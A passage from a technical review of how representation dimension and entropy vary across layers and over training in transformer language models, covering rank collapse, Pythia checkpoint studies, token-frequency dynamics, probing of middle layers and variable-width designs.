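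GPT-2 Small may be an exception, because its trained version aligns more pairs than the random GPT-2 Large does. A large shared component could explain this, and also the cosines near 1 that Ethayarajh found in GPT-2's last layer. Comparing centred cosines in trained and random versions of GPT-2 Small would show whether training counteracts alignment there too.

Effective rank on raw vectors is harder to compare between trained and untrained models. Kalvakolanu (2026), in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, found an average effective rank (unsquared) of 17.5 at the end of an eight-layer transformer with random weights. Trained GPT-2 had 4.2 at layer 8. These figures don't show that training lowers dimension instead of protecting it, because they come from different architectures and because a low raw effective rank can come from either tokens becoming alike or the single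 component that dominates GPT-2's middle layers.

In the same paper, Kalvakolanu reduced every attention weight matrix to the largest eighth of its singular directions. In the random network this raised the final effective rank from 17.5 to 39.9. In trained GPT-2 it lowered the rank from 4.2 to 3.6 and raised the average cosine between tokens from 0.61 to 0.69. The change made tokens more alike only in the trained network, apparently because trained heads use some of the weaker directions to attend selectively, which keeps tokens distinct. The test used only a few sentences and models of up to 355 million parameters.

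Attention sinks offer another way for trained heads to limit averaging, since a head that attends mostly to BOS adds little to the stream.

Representations in a network with random layers can be low-dimensional because of trained embeddings rather than averaging. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the random weights inside two-layer decoders and trained only the embeddings and the output step. With vectors of 1,024 entries, these models solved modular addition, ten-digit addition, a memory search and a bracket-matching task with 100% accuracy. The trained embeddings confined the representations to a few dimensions where the random layers happened to compute the right function. The models still needed width, and with only 16 entries, accuracy on modular addition fell to 1.3%, probably because a narrow network offers far fewer subspaces. Two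 layers are too few to test repeated averaging, but the result shows that the embeddings can determine the dimension of a network's representations as much as attention does.

### Forcing a language model to collapse

If averaging threatens dimension and residual connections protect it, then weakening those connections should cause a collapse. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, did this during the training of small decoders with 12 and 24 layers and 9 to 11 million parameters. They multiplied the old vector by a factor $\alpha$ before each addition,

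$$x \leftarrow \alpha x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow \alpha x + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x)),$$

and lowered $\alpha$ from its normal value of 1 to 0.02. They measured the centred stable rank of the token vectors in the last layer and counted a value below 1.5 as collapse.

The networks had not collapsed at $\alpha = 0.1$, and did so only when $\alpha$ fell to between 0.02 and 0.03. So the averaging mechanism can cause collapse, but in these models it did so only when the residual connection was almost completely removed.

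Other measurements make it unlikely that a single oversized token caused the low centred stable rank in the collapsed networks. Attention in these networks was nearly uniform, with 94 to 99% of the maximum entropy, compared with 65 to 69% in healthy ones. Their loss rose to about 7.6 nats per token, close to the 7.64 nats of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone, so they had lost nearly all use of context. Llama-3-8B, by contrast, predicts text well even though its within-prompt entropy is close to zero in its middle layers, so its compression valley can't be a collapse of this kind.

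Collapsed networks did not recover with further training at the low value of $\alpha$. Noci and colleagues had predicted the reason for networks at initialisation: when all tokens are alike, changing where a token attends doesn't change the average it receives, so the query and key weights get no gradient from the loss. Hofmann and Mäder confirmed this in 17 of 18 collapsed networks, where the gradient on those weights was below $10^{-6}$ in every layer, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. Adding a loss term that rewarded higher rank did not help, because its gradient hardly reached the layers near the output where the collapse became complete.

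Restoring $\alpha$ to 1 brought the gradient back before any weight had changed, and all 18 networks recovered their rank when $\alpha$ returned to 1 gradually. The networks needed a much stronger residual connection to recover than to stay healthy. During the gradual return, the 24-layer networks recovered only once $\alpha$ had reached 1, partly because recovery takes time. When Hofmann and Mäder instead raised $\alpha$ in one step, all eight networks in the main study recovered at 0.6, seven at 0.3, and only two at 0.1. Every network whose rank recovered after either treatment still ended the experiment with a loss 0.21 to 0.56 nats above a healthy network's, perhaps partly because it had lost training time during the collapse.

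## How the depth profile forms during training

Pythia's entropy valley and its peak in intrinsic dimension both form during training, and neither is present at the first step. EleutherAI, which built the Pythia models, published their weights at many points of training, and three of the studies described above measured these checkpoints. Their results seem to conflict because one kind of dimension falls during training while another rises.

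### Three measurements of Pythia checkpoints

| Study | Models | Measured over | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | Pythia-410M | All tokens of a text | Entropy falls steadily in the middle layers |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Pythia-410M, 6.9B, 12B | All tokens of a text | Long BOS vector, attention sinks and low entropy all present by about step 1,000 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | Last tokens of many texts | Intrinsic dimension rises at every layer and becomes more peaked |

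The first two rows concern the same quantity, and both include Pythia-410M. Training lasts 143,000 steps, so the long BOS vector appears within the first 0.7% of it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues took no measurements between steps 1 and 1,000, so the three changes could have happened one after another in that interval. They also used only one maths problem, but this matters less because the first token's vector doesn't depend on the text that follows.

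Entropy can keep falling after step 1,000 if the first token's vector keeps getting longer relative to the others. Plotting entropy against that vector's relative length at each checkpoint would show whether this lengthening explains the steady decline.

Skean and colleagues also found that the earliest layers change little after the initial phase of training. They connect this with the idea that early layers assemble word pieces into a basic representation and then stay fixed. A simpler explanation is that the long vector appears at layer 5 in Pythia-410M, so it can't lower the entropy of earlier layers.

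The rise in intrinsic dimension is compatible with these changes because the measurement excludes the first token. Training can lengthen the first token's vector in every text while also making the last tokens of different texts differ in more ways at the same depth.

The shape of the intrinsic dimension curve may also form early. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* reports TwoNN estimates for an 8-billion-parameter model at five checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 20,000, using 5,000 token vectors pooled from many texts. At all five checkpoints, the estimate rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle or later layers and declines towards the output.

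Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, measured the effective dimension of ordinary tokens. They excluded the first few tokens of each document and any others with unusually long vectors, then computed the centred participation ratio of the rest, in documents of up to 16,384 tokens. In Pythia-1.4B this ratio drops sharply early in training, recovers, and falls again late. Ordinary tokens therefore lose dimensions during training, but they keep many. In eight fully trained models, the ratio rises slightly over the first layers and then declines gradually, with a typical value of 117 in the second half of the network.

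Song and colleagues also ran 156 networks after replacing the weights inside the layers with random ones. When the random weights were small, the representations within each document moved towards a few directions with depth in most networks. When the weights were large, the representations in most networks spread over very many directions and lost the differences between documents. The depth profile before training therefore depends on the size of the initial weights. The trained models, which came from four institutions, were similar to one another.

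### Expansion and compression during pretraining

The drop, recovery and late fall in Pythia-1.4B resemble a sequence that Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, had found across prompts. They followed Pythia models and OLMo-2, a family from the research institute AI2, through pretraining. At each checkpoint they took the last token's vector from 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens, mostly at the last layer. Their main measure, RankMe, is the exponentiated matrix-based entropy of these vectors after centring. They also fitted a power law to the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal directions,

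$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means that variance is concentrated in fewer directions. At $\alpha = 1$ the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it has about a third.

While the learning rate is still ramping up, the vectors collapse onto a few directions, and the text models generate is very repetitive. At step 1,000, OLMo-2-7B continued a sentence about a ship sailing towards the horizon with several lines describing the sky as "dark, dark, dark". RankMe then grows two- to threefold and later falls again. In OLMo-2-7B, further rises and falls follow late in training.

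To find out what the models learn in each phase, Li and colleagues compared the models' predictions with those of a lookup table. For each token, the table finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data, and predicts the token from what followed that stretch in the data. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, 72% of these stretches were at most four tokens long. Pythia's agreement with the table rose during the expansion, peaked near its end and then levelled off. Its accuracy on TriviaQA began to climb steeply at about the time agreement peaked, while its accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases.

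Li and colleagues associate the expansion with memorising short phrases and the compression with learning to use longer contexts. The timing fits this account, but it is weak evidence that compression helps. RankMe correlated negatively with SciQ accuracy across Pythia checkpoints (−0.64 to −0.89), but so would anything else that declines over much of training. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

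These phases occur during training and are separate from the rise and fall in dimension across layers. The intermediate layers go through the same phases as the last layer, so the whole depth curve seems to move down, up and down again, which it could do without changing shape.

Late in training, RankMe falls while intrinsic dimension keeps growing. These results also appear to conflict, since both studies used last-token vectors of Pythia models. However, both would occur if a few directions gained variance, which lowers any spectral measure but has little effect on which texts are nearest neighbours. *IdEst* (2026), a study of self-supervised learning, reports the opposite combination. The better of its pretrained models tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension (correlation with accuracy −0.74) and a higher effective rank (0.49).

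### Skewed token frequencies as a cause

Li and colleagues trace the phases to two facts about language modelling. Some tokens are far more common than others, and the vectors have far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. They studied a model small enough to analyse, with a matrix $F$ that holds one feature vector per context and an output matrix $W$ that turns features into scores for each token. Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for next-token prediction, changes both matrices according to

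$$\dot F = -\eta\, A W^\top, \qquad \dot W = -\eta\, F^\top A .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $A$ holds the errors, meaning the predicted probability of each token minus 1 for the correct token and minus 0 for the others. If $F$ and $W$ start out balanced ($F^\top F = WW^\top$), they keep the same singular values, and each of these changes as

$$\dot\sigma_i = \eta\, r_i\, \sigma_i, \qquad r_i = -u_i^\top A\, v_i ,$$

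where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the corresponding singular vectors of $F$ and $W$. A direction therefore grows in proportion to its current size, and faster the more of the remaining error it would correct.

Common tokens cause most of the error at first, so the model separates them before rare ones, and effective rank grows as its predictions of them become more confident. By the time the model separates rare tokens, no free directions are left, so it reuses existing ones, and most of the new information goes into the direction with the largest singular value. After about 200 steps of the simulation, the largest singular value grew faster than the second, and RankMe fell.

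If all singular values grow in proportion to their size, their shares of the total stay the same, so effective rank doesn't fall. It falls only if $r_i$ is larger for the leading directions, which depends on the data. In control experiments, the late compression disappeared when all tokens were equally common and when there were at least as many dimensions as tokens, which supports a role for both unequal token frequencies and limited dimensions. In the preprint of *Tracing the Representation Geometry*, it also disappeared when squared error replaced cross-entropy.

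The analysis assumes that contexts have nothing in common, so that learning about one never affects another, but real contexts overlap heavily. It also models only one layer, whose features feed directly into the output matrix like those of a transformer's last layer, so it can't distinguish middle layers from late ones. BERT, Mamba and Pythia all train with cross-entropy on vocabularies that have skewed token frequencies and are much larger than the models' hidden dimensions, yet their entropy curves across depth differ. Token frequencies may well explain why dimension falls late in pretraining, but they can't explain why entropy dips in the middle layers of some architectures and not others.

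Models with the same amount of compression can also perform differently. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) trained 108 small models with different sizes, amounts of data, batch sizes, learning rates and weight decay. The effective rank of the output matrix, which in the simple model has the same singular values as the features, only loosely predicted performance on tasks.

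### Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions. Li and colleagues studied one such training sequence, AI2's Tülu 3.1 recipe applied to Llama-3.1-8B.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Effect on RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to instructions | Rises throughout |
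| Direct preference optimization | Pairs of answers, one preferred over the other | Rises throughout |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Its own attempts, scored by an automatic check | Falls throughout |

One hypothesis is that supervised fine-tuning makes the model memorise individual examples, which takes more directions in representation space. Preference training pushes the representations of good and bad answers apart, and similar contrastive methods raise effective rank in image models. Reinforcement learning strengthens the model's existing behaviours that earn a reward, so its attempts could become more alike.

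A test on competition maths problems fits this last idea. It measured pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than its predecessor at 16 attempts but lower at 256. Less varied attempts can produce this reversal. Suppose one model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts, while another solves one problem in half of its attempts and never solves the other. With 16 attempts per problem, the first model averages 15% and the second 50%. With 256 attempts, the first averages 92% and the second still averages 50%.

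These results come from a single model family at its last layer, and the three stages differ in their data as well as their objectives. Other fine-tuning results are mixed. Liu, Paquette and Sous found in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* that variance becomes more concentrated with fine-tuning and from layer to layer. Skean and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics and step-by-step solutions. They found higher within-prompt entropy in the maths version and suggest that it retains more context, but a change in the relative length of the first token's vector would have the same effect on the entropy.

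How training changes the depth profile also depends on the model's starting weights. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares two versions of a 28-layer model trained on the same time series data with the same objective, one starting from random weights and the other from language pretraining. The random version quickly lost effective rank in nearly all layers. The pretrained version was already compressed and lost only a moderate amount on average. Its early and late layers lost rank, while its middle layers gained some.

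### A Markov chain experiment without attention

To isolate the effect of the data, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, removed attention altogether. Their networks have six residual MLP layers with vectors of 64 entries. The text is artificial, made of 64-token sequences from a vocabulary of 16, in which the probabilities for each token depend only on the token before it. Such a sequence is a Markov chain. Correlations between its tokens die away over a typical distance of

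$$\xi = \frac{-1}{\ln|\lambda_2|},$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities. One chain had $\xi \approx 1.2$ and lost nearly all memory of a token within about five steps. The other had $\xi \approx 6.7$ and took about 31.

The networks were trained to fill in hidden tokens, as BERT was. At each of 10,000 steps, a zero vector replaced 15% of the tokens, and the loss included only those positions. The measurement used 64 sequences with no tokens hidden, and each of the 4,096 positions supplied one row of the matrix. The table gives the effective rank (unsquared, without centring) for the chain with short correlations.

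| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| After training | 14.4 | 13.6 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

With long correlations, the rank stayed between about 8 and 11 at every layer. Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude that training discards information irrelevant to the prediction and keeps the rest, much as physicists average out small-scale detail when they describe a large system.

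Most of the drop in rank came suddenly, late in training. At layer 3 the rank was still near 8 at step 8,000, and it had fallen to 3.4 by the end. The paper dates the drop to steps 9,000 to 10,000 in one place and 8,000 to 9,000 in another. The loss had settled long before then, so the drop did not noticeably improve the predictions.

Haggi-Mani and Rish also warn that the choice of evaluation batch can create a false collapse. When they averaged the vectors of each sequence before measuring, the rank for the chain with long correlations appeared to fall by a factor of 6.5 between the first layer and the last. When they used one row per position, it didn't fall. They explain that this chain stays among a few tokens for much of a sequence, so the 64 averages fall into a few groups regardless of the network. This can't be the whole explanation, because the sequences are equally repetitive at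 every layer and the averaged rank still fell with depth. A component that all tokens share may contribute, since averaging cancels the differences between tokens and leaves the shared part. The warning applies to any measurement on averaged tokens, including the dataset entropy in *Layer by Layer*.

The experiment is weaker evidence about data and objective than its conclusion suggests. Without attention, a hidden position receives no information about its neighbours. Its input is always the same zero vector, so the network can do no better than predict each token's overall frequency. Haggi-Mani and Rish acknowledge this, and that the networks therefore can't use the correlations in either chain. Since neighbouring tokens are equally useless for the prediction in both chains, their relevance can't explain why only one network collapsed.

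The ranks are measured on the vectors of the visible tokens, but these tokens never affect the loss, so their vectors change only as a side effect of what the network learns about the zero vector. The linear map from tokens to vectors receives no gradient from a zero input and should not change, so the drop from 16.0 to 14.4 at layer 0 needs another explanation.

One possible side effect is that the layers' bias terms add the same large vector to every position. Centring would remove this vector. However, the vector would have to be about forty times as long as the differences between tokens to lower the rank to 1.7 on its own. A similarity measure that does centre the vectors also changed over the first three layers, so the differences between tokens must have changed too.

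Token frequencies are another possible cause. The setting that lengthened the correlations also made a few tokens much more common than the rest, whereas the chain with short correlations used all 16 about equally. A better control would be a chain that repeats its last token three quarters of the time and otherwise follows the short-correlation chain's rule. It has exactly the same token frequencies as the short-correlation chain but much longer correlations. If its network also collapsed, correlation length would not be the cause.

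Small transformers with attention give better evidence that the task matters. Kang (2026), in *Understanding Residual Stream Compression, Expansion, and Complexity Through Erank*, trained such models on modular addition, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they suddenly learn the general rule. During that late improvement, the later layers lost much more effective rank than the earlier ones. When Kang froze the first layer's weights so that it could not compress, the network still learned the rule, and the compression moved to later layers. On this task, learning the rule coincided with compression, but the depth of the compression depended on which layers were free to change.

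## Whether the compressed layers lose information

A layer with low effective dimension may have lost information about the text, or it may still hold all of it in directions that vary very little. A plot of effective dimension against depth looks the same in both cases. Suppose each of 10,000 vectors has two coordinates, a random number with a standard deviation of 100 and a label that is either +1 or −1. The label accounts for 0.01% of the variance, so every spectral measure based on squared singular values gives a dimension of about 1. The label also hardly affects the cosine between two vectors. But a classifier can still recover the label every time from the sign of the second coordinate.

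Later layers can do what this classifier does. Each sublayer normalises every token's vector separately, so an oversized first token doesn't shrink the others. A large component within a token's own vector is more of an obstacle, because normalisation then shrinks the rest of that vector. If the component holds 99% of the squared length, the rest has only a tenth of the vector's length after normalisation, but the sublayer's weights can multiply the rest by ten.

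Strictly speaking, decoders almost never lose any of the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different last-token vectors. The squared distance between the two vectors is a function of the model's weights, and it is smooth enough that it must be zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume. Some choice of weights always separates the prompts, for example one that makes the last token attend to the first place where they differ, which rules out the first case. Random initial weights therefore give the prompts different vectors with probability one, and gradient descent preserves this. The model computes its last vector from the token vectors of any earlier layer, so no earlier layer can merge two prompts either.

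The proof doesn't account for rounding by computers, but Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. They also recovered exact prompts from the token vectors of a single layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so their algorithm tries vocabulary items until one reproduces that vector, then repeats this for each later token.

The proof, however, requires only that two vectors differ, even slightly. It leaves open whether the rest of the network uses such small differences.

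### How many directions the later layers need

In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) kept only $k$ directions of a layer's vectors, set the others to their average, and ran the remaining layers as usual. Although one direction holds 90% of the variance in the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, keeping 32 of the 896 directions there ruined the predictions. Keeping about 256 gave a perplexity of 14.3, compared with 13.2 for the intact model. The last layer needed 640 directions to stay within 15% of the intact perplexity. The middle layer therefore needs fewer directions than the last, but still hundreds.

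In six models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the last layer needed 71 to 88% of its dimensions to keep perplexity within 5% of the uncompressed model's. With a tolerance of 15%, it needed 50 to 75%. These figures are upper limits, since a better choice of directions might need fewer dimensions. They are also averages over tokens that need very different numbers of dimensions. In GPT-2, 34% of predictions were preserved with 8 dimensions, while 39% needed more than 128, and rare words made up much of the second group.

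The variance along a direction can be a poor guide to how much that direction affects the model's output. Quemy moved the last-layer vectors of GPT-2 the same small distance along different directions. Moving them along the eight directions with the most variance changed the predicted distribution by 0.12 nats on average, compared with 0.56 for eight random directions and 6.0 for the eight to which the output is most sensitive. In the final layers of Pythia and Qwen2.5, where no direction dominates, choosing directions by variance worked about as well as choosing them by their effect on the output scores.

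In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found a similar mismatch in GPT-2's middle layers. Eight directions held about 95% of the variance in blocks 3 to 8, but keeping only those directions raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. The first token probably explains much of this mismatch. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that leaving out the first token of each sequence lowers the largest component's share of GPT-2's variance from 97% to 4%. Salfati's eight directions would then mostly describe a vector that is nearly the same in every text. In Pythia-160M, leaving out the first token lowers the share only from 92% to 88%, so other tokens must also differ strongly along the dominant direction.

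### Embedding tasks, probes and next-token prediction

Testing a layer's vectors on other tasks shows which information is easy to extract from them. Skean and colleagues tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which include classifying texts, grouping similar ones and ranking search results. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

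Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran the same 32 tasks on five decoders of up to 8 billion parameters, and scores again peaked between 25% and 75% of the models' depth. They also trained a linear classifier on each layer for several question-answering datasets and a sentiment task. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then declined.

Next-token prediction, by contrast, improves with depth. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied each model's own output step to its intermediate layers, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from above 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 in the last layer. In the larger models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions, measured the same way, stayed nearly flat until about halfway through the layers and then rose sharply.

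The output step is trained to read the last layer, so it may miss information that a middle layer holds in another form. Salfati trained new output steps for three blocks of Mistral-7B and measured how often their top predictions matched the full model's.

| Block (of 32) | Model's own output step | Trained output step |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.5% | 30.2% |
| 23 | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| 27 | 33.7% | 49.4% |

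At block 15, training raised agreement more than fivefold, so much of the information that seemed missing was present but hard for the original output step to read. The trained versions were trained on only about 8,000 tokens, and more data might raise agreement further. Even with training, agreement still increases with depth, as one would expect if the later layers continue to refine the prediction.

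In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models add much less to the residual stream than layers in the first half. They conclude that the later layers mostly make fine adjustments. These adjustments could improve next-word prediction while making a text's topic or sentiment harder to read from the hidden representations.

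### The same layer with and without a trained reader

Chen and colleagues' experiment on choosing skills with Qwen3-32B shows how much the result can depend on how a layer is read. At each of six depths, they trained one linear map for tasks and another for skill documents, each reducing a vector from 5,120 entries to 768. They compared every task token with every token of a document and counted only each task token's best match. They then measured recall at 20, the share of the right skills that appear among the top 20 results.

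Layer 44, where the entropy is lowest, performed best of the six layers tested with trained maps but second-worst of the 34 tested with raw cosine similarity. For the raw comparison, Chen and colleagues averaged each text's token vectors. With this method, recall in a library of 4,000 documents was 0.503 at layer 44 and 0.916 at layer 60.

The low score therefore doesn't mean that layer 44 has lost the information needed to choose a skill. But the trained maps may not account for the whole reversal, because the untrained comparison also averaged over tokens, which can obscure the few words that identify the right skill. The result also doesn't establish that low entropy makes a layer better. Of the six trained depths, only layer 44 is at the entropy minimum, and the nearest others are layers 32 and 55, so layer 44 could be best because of its depth rather than its low entropy.

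### An entropy that grows with depth

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, measured a different kind of entropy, which grows with depth. It estimates how many bits it takes to reconstruct a whole set of hidden vectors. To measure it, they trained small networks to turn a vector into a string of zeros and ones and back again, with a penalty for using more bits than necessary.

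Cho and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.2-1B's vectors for 262,144 texts from the Pile, one token position at a time. At a given position, entropy was higher in deeper layers. It also rose with the number of preceding tokens before levelling off, which happened later in deeper layers. They infer that each layer can hold a limited amount of information about the context, and that deeper layers hold more.

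This increase doesn't contradict the entropy valley, because it was measured across prompts and the valley was measured within individual prompts. Some of the increase may come from the method. The training loss adds the reconstruction error to an entropy penalty of fixed weight. Hidden vectors usually get longer with depth, which makes reconstruction errors larger, so minimizing the loss favors using more bits.

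More information about the context is not always more useful. On a sentiment task, adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the entropy at the last token while accuracy rose. Cho and colleagues suggest that the examples help the model suppress details that don't matter for the task.

### Narrowing the middle of the network

If the middle layers of a decoder really need fewer directions, it should be possible to make them narrower. Wu and colleagues tried this in *Variable-Width Transformers*. They compared models with the same number of layers and parameters. A layer's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width $d_\ell$, so matching a model of constant width $d$ over $L$ layers requires

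$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} d_\ell^2 = d^2, \qquad\text{which implies}\qquad \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} d_\ell < d$$

whenever the widths differ. A variable-width model therefore has a smaller average width, which saves some computation in attention and some of the memory that stores earlier tokens.

One experiment compared four shapes of 500-million-parameter model: widening with depth, narrowing with depth, widest in the middle and narrowest in the middle. The models with a narrow middle worked best, although a wide middle had been expected to. Placing the narrowest layer three quarters of the way through the model, at 30% of the normal width, worked well at several model sizes.

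The formula for the widths gives the first and last layers of the 2-billion-parameter version about 3,000 coordinates and makes about 25 of its 40 layers narrower than the constant-width model's 1,600. This version reached a slightly lower loss than the constant-width model with 2.5% less training computation and a 10.9% smaller average width. The variable-width design also had a lower loss at the three smaller sizes and in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Wu and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that their design needs 22% less training computation to match the 2-billion-parameter constant-width model.

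Skipped coordinates return in later layers, so the experiment doesn't force all information through the narrowest layer. Wu and colleagues tested how much this matters in the 500-million-parameter models, using the best of several settings for each method.

| How the skipped coordinates return | Loss |
|---|---|
| Constant width, nothing skipped | 3.138 |
| Copied from the last layer that used them | 3.099 |
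| Filled with zeros | 3.124 |
| Predicted by a trained linear map | 3.150 |

With zeros, everything that reaches the later layers has to pass through the narrowest one, yet the loss is slightly below the baseline. A decoder trained this way therefore doesn't need full width in the middle. Copying works even better, so later layers benefit from information that the middle layers neither read nor change.

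Quemy's finding that trained models depend on hundreds of directions is compatible with this. A model trained with 1,600 coordinates may spread its information over most of them, and removing some afterwards damages the model. A model trained with fewer coordinates can learn to store the information more compactly. So the constant-width model probably used its width, but not very efficiently.

The variable-width model's higher entropy in the narrow layers is weaker evidence about this than the losses. An oversized token could explain the constant-width model's near-zero entropy, and the copied coordinates may raise the variable-width model's entropy. Activation counts inside the MLPs are more informative. Wu and colleagues counted how often each MLP coordinate exceeded 0.1 over about 253,000 tokens and found that the variable-width model used its coordinates more evenly. An oversized token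 hardly affects these counts, because each token counts at most once per coordinate.

### Does compression make the middle layers better?

Skean and colleagues argue that middle layers do well on embedding tasks because they discard noise and keep what matters. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues similarly argue that classification and retrieval get easier when the relevant features lie in a low-dimensional space.

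BERT and Mamba are evidence against both versions. Their intermediate layers also outperform their last layers on the 32 tasks, although BERT's entropy stays high and Mamba has no deep valley. A deep valley is therefore not necessary for intermediate layers to outperform the last one.

Skean and colleagues found that entropy and task scores are related across the layers of Pythia-410M. They used distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and has no sign, so it can't show whether lower entropy goes with better scores. Many other quantities that change with depth would also give a high value. The match in depth found by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues is not very specific either, because their compressed phase runs from 20% to 85% of the network, and a layer picked at random would fall inside it about two times in three.

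The theory in *Layer by Layer* gives a reason to expect compression to hurt performance on embedding tasks. These tasks need vectors that distinguish one text from another. Skean and colleagues link this ability to high entropy across texts, and argue that too little variety among the tokens of each text can limit it. Compression might still help by removing differences that are irrelevant to a task, but within-prompt entropy doesn't distinguish those from the useful ones.

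A change of function in the last layers explains more of the results. BERT, Mamba and Pythia are all trained to predict words, so their last layers may keep details that help with prediction rather than a general description of the text. This would also explain why probe accuracy falls in the later layers while next-token prediction improves. The image model BEiT is an exception. It is trained to reconstruct hidden patches, yet its classification accuracy rises up to the final layers.

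Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' ablation, which removes the entropy valley without retraining, could test the compression account directly. If the ablated model's middle layers score as well as before on the 32 tasks, the valley does not explain their good performance. If their scores fall, researchers would need a control to check whether the ablation had also damaged the model in other ways, for instance by removing its attention sinks.
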